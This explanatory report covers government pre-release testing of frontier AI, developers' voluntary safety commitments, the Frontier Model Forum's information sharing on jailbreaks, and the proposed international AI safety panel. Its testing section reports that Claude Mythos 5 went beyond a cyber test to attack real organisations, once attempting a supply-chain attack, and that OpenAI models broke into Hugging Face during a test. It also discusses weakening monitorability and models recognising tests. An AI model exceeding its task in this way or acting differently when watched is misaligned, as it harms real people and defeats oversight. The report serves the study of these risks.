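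UK AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then "substantially exceeded" both trends, although the institute did not know whether this was the start of a new trend.

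The two accounts measure different things, and the programming benchmark can show little further progress once scores approach 100%. AISI's figures are more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks. They also come from a body that the developers do not fund, which is much of the reason for having a public tester. Meserole cited the GPT-5.5 result as evidence of what models can do, but did not connect it with any change in the model's release.

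A July 2026 test of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, showed that testing a model with safeguards off can be both informative and dangerous. The institute asked the model to find a flag in a simulated network and gave it internet access, as an attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on.

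AISI staff later reran the task in a simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model's written reasoning often treated the targets as part of the simulation without good grounds. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Testers could not have learned this from seeing only whether the model had found the flag.

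The incident most clearly affected the institute itself, which suspended its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and the institute published their investigations on the same day later that month, which suggests that the incident had not ended their cooperation.

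UK AISI tests frontier models before release and drew on that testing for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026. In monitoring, a second AI system reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. Staff had been tracking the properties that make this possible since May. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

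Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret if the model can recognise the test, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers would need access to the model's reasoning, and perhaps its internal workings, to judge how far to trust its good behaviour, because more time with the model would not be enough on its own.

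It is harder to find out what companies do with the test results. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute's specialists search for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards under voluntary arrangements. A UK government factsheet says the institute's findings have strengthened the safeguards on real products. NIST writes that its agreements are "driving voluntary product improvements", but gives no examples. Although these accounts all come from the governments themselves, they make it likely that testing has improved some safeguards. There is little public evidence, however, that a government test has ever delayed or stopped a release.

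### Testing by consent

Neither government has made this testing compulsory. The American order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance for a new model, as the law-firm blog Alston Privacy notes. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government is inviting companies to take its cyber tests "rather than compelling them". In October 2026, UK AISI likewise wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

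A company can submit one model and keep back the next. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to give AISI a model in September 2026, for the second time in a month. At the time, the White House was asking American developers to withhold new models from Britain, though the request was short-lived.

All the companies in the American agreements are American or American-owned, so Chinese developers are not included. Western governments can test a Chinese model once anyone can download it, but by then attackers can download it too.

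Even with wider participation, government testing would not cover the period before a model is ready to be tested. AISI warned in October that risks were now appearing during development. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July. A government test that starts shortly before release comes too late to prevent such harm.

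## Have companies kept their other safety promises to governments?

Companies have also promised governments that they will assess the risks of their models, publish what they find and protect the models from theft. They have kept many of these promises at least in part. Most leading developers publish safety policies and test reports, but some reports have come out weeks after the model, many policies are vague, and companies reveal little about their security.

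Companies made their main promises through a White House initiative in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and in the Paris Call of November 2026. All are voluntary, and none created a body to check whether companies comply.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies accepted them in September, and Apple did in July 2024. Each promised to have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find weaknesses, and to share what it learned about risks with governments and the other companies. They also promised to protect the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their new models could and could not do. The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-generated pictures and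 sound, research on harm to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company's score is the share of its answers that were yes.

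The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the July group's extra two months explain the difference.

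Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is consistent with those 11 zeros and the paper's report that no company earned all three points.

A zero here may mean that a company has poor security or that it does not discuss its security publicly. A detailed public description of a company's defences would help a thief, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. The study measures what companies disclose, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company failed to act.

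Google DeepMind had given Britain's institute a model before release, but Google got no point for sharing information with governments because Wang and colleagues did not count press reports such as Politico's. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, for their agreements with the American institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements in 2026, so both would probably earn it today.

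The scoring method can also overstate companies' performance. The average score for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound was 92%, largely because half of the companies made no models that produce them and got the points anyway. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American institute, but the researchers found only seven that belonged to a forum known to share information about risks. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

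Even a perfect score would not prove that the White House had changed a company's behaviour. All 16 companies, for example, reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment made a difference.

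### Seoul and the summits that followed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more demanding. Britain and South Korea announced them with 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the number of companies later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a policy for managing severe risks, called a safety framework, by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks companies to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable and to explain how they will keep risks below them. If a company cannot keep a risk below its threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies must also explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. They may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much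 sensitive commercial information, but should share these details with their home governments "as appropriate".

By the time the frameworks were due, the summits had turned to other subjects. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its own the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI there. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk at the summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around Paris. Speakers said little even about the harm AI was already doing.

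According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the final declaration contained nothing concrete about AI safety and did not mention the International AI Safety Report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Britain and the United States refused to sign it, for different reasons. The British government thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. That name continued the move away from safety, though a name is only weak evidence of what delegates discussed.

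Publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check. Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, 01.ai, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai.

The twelve frameworks that did exist varied considerably in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's 34% and its 80% on the White House commitments reflect different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for minimal evidence that a company had acted, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how fully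 its policy matched the practice of industries with decades of experience.

The researchers, who did the work at the non-profit SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a developer that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting better practices that at least one competitor has already committed to.

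Because of some of these faults, the frameworks also fall short of what the companies agreed to in Seoul. The Seoul text requires that the company or outsiders be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies also promised to publicly explain changes to their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

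Most frameworks also leave the hardest decisions open. A company "may consider" pausing development, for instance, and it is often unclear who would decide. Several companies judge their risks partly by what competitors are doing, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others could lower theirs in response.

As with the White House study, it is hard to draw conclusions about companies' conduct from this one, because it scores what they have written down. A company may do more or less than its framework requires.

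### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

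On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google releases such models in a limited way, improves them with users' feedback, and publishes the test results when it launches the production version. But TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

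On 16 April Google published a brief model card, the document in which it usually summarises its safety tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, which showed that the model's abilities had improved significantly, but not yet to a dangerous level, in areas including hacking. The expanded card mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 members of the British Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

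Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that outside testers helped to check the safety of its models, and that those for Gemini 2.5 included Britain's AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

Much of the dispute depends on when Google "deployed" the model. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment but does not define the word. It could mean the day the public first got access, as the lawmakers argued, or the launch of the finished product, as Doshi's explanation implies. In May Google still described the final version as forthcoming, so the April reports came after deployment under the first definition but before it under the second.

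| Seoul promise | If deployment began on 25 March | If deployment meant the production launch |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Kept, if Google ran the internal tests it described | Kept, on the same condition |
| Consider outside tests "as appropriate" | The British institute received the model too late to inform the decision | The institute may have received it in time |
| Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | A brief report followed after 22 days and detailed results after 34 | Both reports came out beforehand |
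| Explain whether governments help assess the model | Google confirmed the British institute's role five months later | Google still confirmed it only after the launch |

The lawmakers' definition suits early assessment better, because a malicious user can do as much with an "experimental" model as with a finished one. Google's approach would make sense for a small trial, since users find faults that a company's own staff miss, but a release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call a trial.

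Even so, the case that Google broke the letter of its promise is weaker than the lawmakers suggested. The Seoul text sets no deadline for public reports. Companies promised to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", and the only governments mentioned in that passage are the companies' own. Google's home government is American, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In their own background paper, the campaigners at PauseAI accuse Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

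The White House pledge covers major public releases, which leaves less room for argument about labels. Google had agreed that its reports on these releases would include safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, but the wording Nolan and Kahn quote contains no deadline for the reports.

The charge that Google did not explain the role of governments is stronger, and it does not depend on what "deployment" means. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Reporters asked Google in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer in the reports it published through June. This promise also has no deadline, but Google could have answered at any time without revealing a trade secret or a dangerous method.

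The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work in each report. A strict rule to publish on release day could lead staff to rush their tests. A company could avoid this by promising a report within a fixed number of weeks and stating in advance which outsiders would have access before release.

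xAI did worse than Google. When TIME published its article in late August, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up the results, 22 days after releasing the tool. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Nolan. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind was close by.

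OpenAI avoided publishing a report on another model, GPT-4.1, by arguing that it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI had a reasonable case, because the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But this means that companies largely decide for themselves which models their promises cover and when those promises fall due.

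### The Paris Call

Macron hosted a leaders' meeting on 9 November 2026 that made safety a central topic again, less than two years after France's own summit had pushed it aside. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he spoke of "real risks to our collective security". Around 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Six governments and ten companies signed the resulting declaration that day, and it remained open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list of signatories and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists. Google, Meta, China and the United States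 had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the discussions.

The developers made two main promises of their own. The first was to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The second was to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, stages that public reports and tests shortly before release often miss.

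The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives testers a few days with a model could keep this promise without giving them longer. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare, but they set no start date.

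The signatories recognised the value of agreeing how to classify serious incidents and of warning one another quickly, but they committed only to exploring whether a new system would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. In that respect it is less demanding of companies than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each developer to set its own limits.

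It is too early to judge whether signatories have kept the Paris Call. The Call would not have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it neither defines deployment nor sets a deadline for disclosing a model's risks. Google has not signed it, so a new dispute over a Google model would again depend on the wording of the older promises.

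## What does the Frontier Model Forum do, and how much of it reaches governments?

In the White House commitments of July 2023, developers promised to share what they learned about risks with governments and with one another. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) that month to help with both kinds of sharing. By mid-2026 the Forum had a working channel for sharing information between companies, but was still only exploring a channel to governments. Officials can read the Forum's public reports, but they depend on individual companies for confidential details.

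### Members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023) listed four objectives: to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the fourth. It now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*).

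Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum still had only these six members in June 2026, when its director, Chris Meserole, listed them for Congress. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither are Mistral AI and xAI, although the Bletchley testing statement names both. Applicants must show that they have the resources to build or deploy frontier models and a record of taking safety seriously. The Forum also expects them to have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and to help pay for its work for at least three years. Companies outside the Forum do not get its confidential warnings about weaknesses in models, even if their own models have the same weaknesses.

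The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, the category for trade associations. Members' fees fund it, and each member appoints one director, according to tax data republished by the website Siviq. At least four of the six directors named in its *Annual Report* for 2024–25 work on policy or public affairs at their companies. The founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report does not mention one.

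The Forum is small. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him arrived the following March. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the year to June 2024 and $3 million the year after, whereas Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce an initial £100 million. Much of the expertise therefore has to come from members' staff.

### The agreement of March 2025

The members took 20 months to agree on how to share confidential information. Until then, the Forum helped with warnings about work that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several ways around models' safeguards, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Specialists and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year defining what they could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing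 Agreement*. In March 2025, all the members signed the resulting agreement, which is voluntary and covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that make a model less safe or secure | Ways around safeguards; harmful material planted in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
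| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; a model's ability to act on its own |

The agreement also limits what a company may do with a rival's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may use the information to detect threats, monitor for misuse, find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, improve its safeguards and prepare for incidents. The information may also be used for safety tests, safety research, internal safety policies and safer training methods. For example, if Google learns that a competitor's model has become much better at planning cyberattacks, it may design a test for the same ability in Gemini, but it may not use the information to improve that ability.

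These limits protect trade secrets, since a company that describes a flaw in its model may reveal something about how it built the model. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but the brief describes no penalty for breaking the rules. The company that supplied the information would also have difficulty detecting misuse, because it would take place inside a competitor's research department.

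### Who hears about a new jailbreak

A jailbreak is a repeatable way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, staff at one member company might find a prompt that makes their own model write working attack software. They would tell the engineers responsible for the safeguards, who would start on a fix. The company would then decide whether to tell its competitors, which the agreement allows but does not require.

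If the company does share the jailbreak, safety staff at the other five companies can try it on their own models. They may find that it works on two of the models, block it there and add it to their tests for future models. The Forum can also use what it learns in guidance and test data for its members, as it has done for questions about biology and computer security that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

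At this point six companies may know about the jailbreak without any government knowing, though a government could still learn of it in several ways.

| Route | Would a government hear of the jailbreak? |
|---|---|
| The Forum's own channel | No, because only members take part |
| The company that found it | Yes, if the company chooses to tell officials |
| A competitor that heard through the Forum | Unclear, since telling a government is not one of the nine permitted uses |
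| Government testing | Only if the testers find the same technique themselves |
| Incident reporting | Only if an incident occurs that the company has to report |
| Publication | Yes, but potential attackers hear at the same time |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, found that two of the Forum members it assessed had promised to alert governments to dangerous models. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed protection above the second of the company's levels. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model reached one of its danger thresholds and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Both promises depend on how dangerous the model is as a whole, so one new jailbreak might not trigger either. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI or Meta.

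Something similar happened in June 2026. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did the same day.

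The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model, Mythos. A source at Anthropic said officials cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the White House put both models under export controls, and users lost access to Fable. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, but the news reached the government because a chief executive already had a call scheduled.

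Anthropic later restored Fable 5 and published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments could discuss them "in consistent terms". The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became known in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

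In November the Forum released its own rating system for cyber jailbreaks, with four almost identical criteria. Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum hopes it will help policymakers as well as companies, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A shared scale might have made the conversation about Fable 5 easier, but it doesn't give companies a reason to start such conversations.

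### Information sharing and incident reporting

The Forum's brief of May 2026 separates information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened, usually because a law or agreement requires it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, gives its signatories between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The brief also describes incident response, the work of containing the damage, which the developer mostly leads.

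The Frontier Model Forum does only the first of these. Two days after the brief, it said in slides presented at a NIST workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The Forum keeps information-sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators. If telling a competitor about a near miss could oblige a company to report it to a regulator, the company would probably say less to both. Fear of penalties and legal liability would have the same effect. The Forum therefore wants laws to require reports only of precisely defined incidents, and prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. It also warns that if the definition is too broad, regulators would get so many reports that they could miss the serious ones.

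That division would suit governments if they had access to the voluntary channel. Without it, a regulator learns of a danger only after it has caused an incident, while the warnings that might have prevented the incident circulate among six companies. The members would also benefit from narrower reporting rules, which would mean less work and less exposure for them. Their argument may still be right, but legislators should also hear from people who don't stand to benefit.

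### The missing channel to governments

In 2023 Anthropic and the other founders wanted the Forum to create "trusted, secure mechanisms" through which companies, governments and others could exchange information about AI safety. The March 2025 agreement restricted sharing to members "at this stage". In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, it would build further channels, including to governments, "as needed". The May brief still describes the exchange among members as a pilot and a first step, and says the Forum is working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

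It makes sense to begin with a small group, because the members run the affected models and can fix them, and each additional recipient increases the risk that a dangerous technique will leak. But these reasons do not explain why other developers should be included before governments, some of which already handle classified information about the same threats. Nearly three years after its founding, the Forum had given no date for a government channel.

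Meserole told Congress in June that many developers already had their own voluntary channels with the US government, including through CAISI, the American testing centre. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones. These separate contacts can reveal more than anything the Forum does, since CAISI often tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The Forum's sharing agreement does not require members to give competitors that access.

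However, each company can tell a government only what it knows. If one group tried to hack three developers in the same week, each developer might see an isolated attempt, and only someone with all three reports would recognise a campaign. The Forum exists to combine such reports. CAISI could do the same if it had good relations with every developer, but its testing agreements cover a different set of companies. In May 2026, Amazon and Meta belonged to the Forum but were not among CAISI's five testing partners, while xAI was a testing partner but not a Forum member.

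Governments could remove some of the obstacles. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when an agency might have to publish information that a company had given it voluntarily.

### What the Forum has produced

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* list. The technical reports explain how a company can put a safety framework into practice by setting danger thresholds, testing whether a model has reached them, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. A March 2025 brief proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The company would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private.

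This is the part of the Forum's work that most clearly reaches governments. The Forum has also sent five formal comments to American officials, on subjects such as the security of AI agents and the misuse of chemical and biological models. Its publications list includes no comments to other governments.

It is harder to tell whether the reports have changed what companies do. All six members have published safety frameworks that treat advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But they had promised governments in Seoul that they would publish such frameworks, so the reports may not be the reason they did. SaferAI found that companies often lacked practices a competitor had already committed to, which suggests that good practice was spreading slowly, although not all the companies it graded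 belonged to the Forum. The Forum's reports are advice, and three of its members reportedly want a separate body to set standards (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that started in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies and from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an investor. The annual report does not break down the contributions, so the developers' share is unclear. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum puts the total allocated at more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum has managed it directly since the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

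The fund's grants have produced tools that governments can use. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs or microscope images. It measures whether a model can help someone whose laboratory work is going wrong, the kind of help a would-be attacker might lack. The test is available to regulators and academics as well as companies, so a government can check a developer's results without writing its own questions.

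### Cooperation against copying

The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, the use of one model's answers as training data for another. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers object when competitors do it on a large scale and against their terms of service. In testimony to the Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to copy from its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter.

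There is a safety argument for this work. Meserole explained that the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the company that made the copy releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. But the three developers would have wanted to stop the copying even if it were safe, because it helps competitors catch up cheaply. The episode shows that rivals can work together when a threat comes from outside the group and costs them all money. It is weaker evidence that a member would readily tell the others about its own embarrassing failure.

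Governments learned about the copying mainly from the companies. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives about it in February 2026, and Google and Anthropic published reports the same month.

### The charge of lobbying

On the day the Forum was founded, Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but use it, since they would always know less about the technology than the companies. He thought lawmakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

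The Forum says that it does not lobby and has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 is consistent with this, showing that it spent at most $2,000 on lobbying, if anything.

How convincing this answer is depends on the definition of lobbying. The Forum shows little sign of campaigning for or against particular bills, and most of its publications are technical. But Meserole's advice to build on existing channels and the Forum's case for narrow reporting rules are both advice about policy, and would count as lobbying under Fagan's broad definition. The policy against lobbying also applies only to the Forum, so its members can still lobby for themselves.

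Outsiders cannot judge the information sharing. The Forum reports that in the first year members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It does not say how many items they shared, how serious these were, whether all six companies contributed or how quickly anyone acted on a warning. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the Forum's updates in 2026 did little to clarify them.

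Most of the secrecy is justified, because publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical time between discovery and notification without revealing any techniques. It could also give CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute a confidential summary of the flaws that had affected several companies, without naming the company that found each one.

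## What was the International Panel on AI Safety meant to be, and what was built instead?

The International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) was a proposed group of independent scientists who would regularly report to governments and the public on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, shares companies' safety knowledge mainly among its own members. Nobody set up the panel, but much of its intended work has gone to the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at the Bletchley summit, and to a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Both depend largely on what companies choose to disclose about what happens inside them.

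### The October 2023 proposal

Two weeks before the summit, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that politicians lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed one before they rushed into "over-regulating". They said a panel of experts could tell politicians which models existed, what each could do, who was using them, and where the technology might be in three years.

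Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a fuller version by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. It had seven authors. Two of them, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then led companies whose models the panel would assess. They knew the technology well, but they also had an interest in what kind of oversight governments tried first. The other five were Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president; Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; and the historian Philip Zelikow.

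The authors set out seven design principles:

1. Experts from around the world would take part, so that governments and companies everywhere could trust the results.
2. Scientists would lead the work and keep it free of opinion and commercial bias.
3. The panel would deal only with safety and security, and leave other questions about AI to other bodies.
4. It would protect companies' intellectual property, so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.
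5. It would avoid acquiring any power to regulate or make policy.
6. It would develop internationally recognised benchmarks for following AI's progress.
7. It would have stable funding that left its analysis completely independent.

At first the panel would only do fact-finding. It could not order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to stay out of policy proposals as well. They thought these limits would make it cheap to run and help it avoid conflicts of interest. Other organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum and national safety institutes, would do the remaining work, with the institutes carrying out research directly. Suleyman and Schmidt left several problems for later discussion, including how to fund the panel in the long term, win broad international support and govern it.

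The two texts differ on how much original work the panel would do. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to gather existing science and do no primary research. The Carnegie version added that the panel would help produce measures of AI's abilities where agreed ones did not exist. That would have been a larger job than summarising research and would probably have required access to the models.

### How far the climate comparison holds

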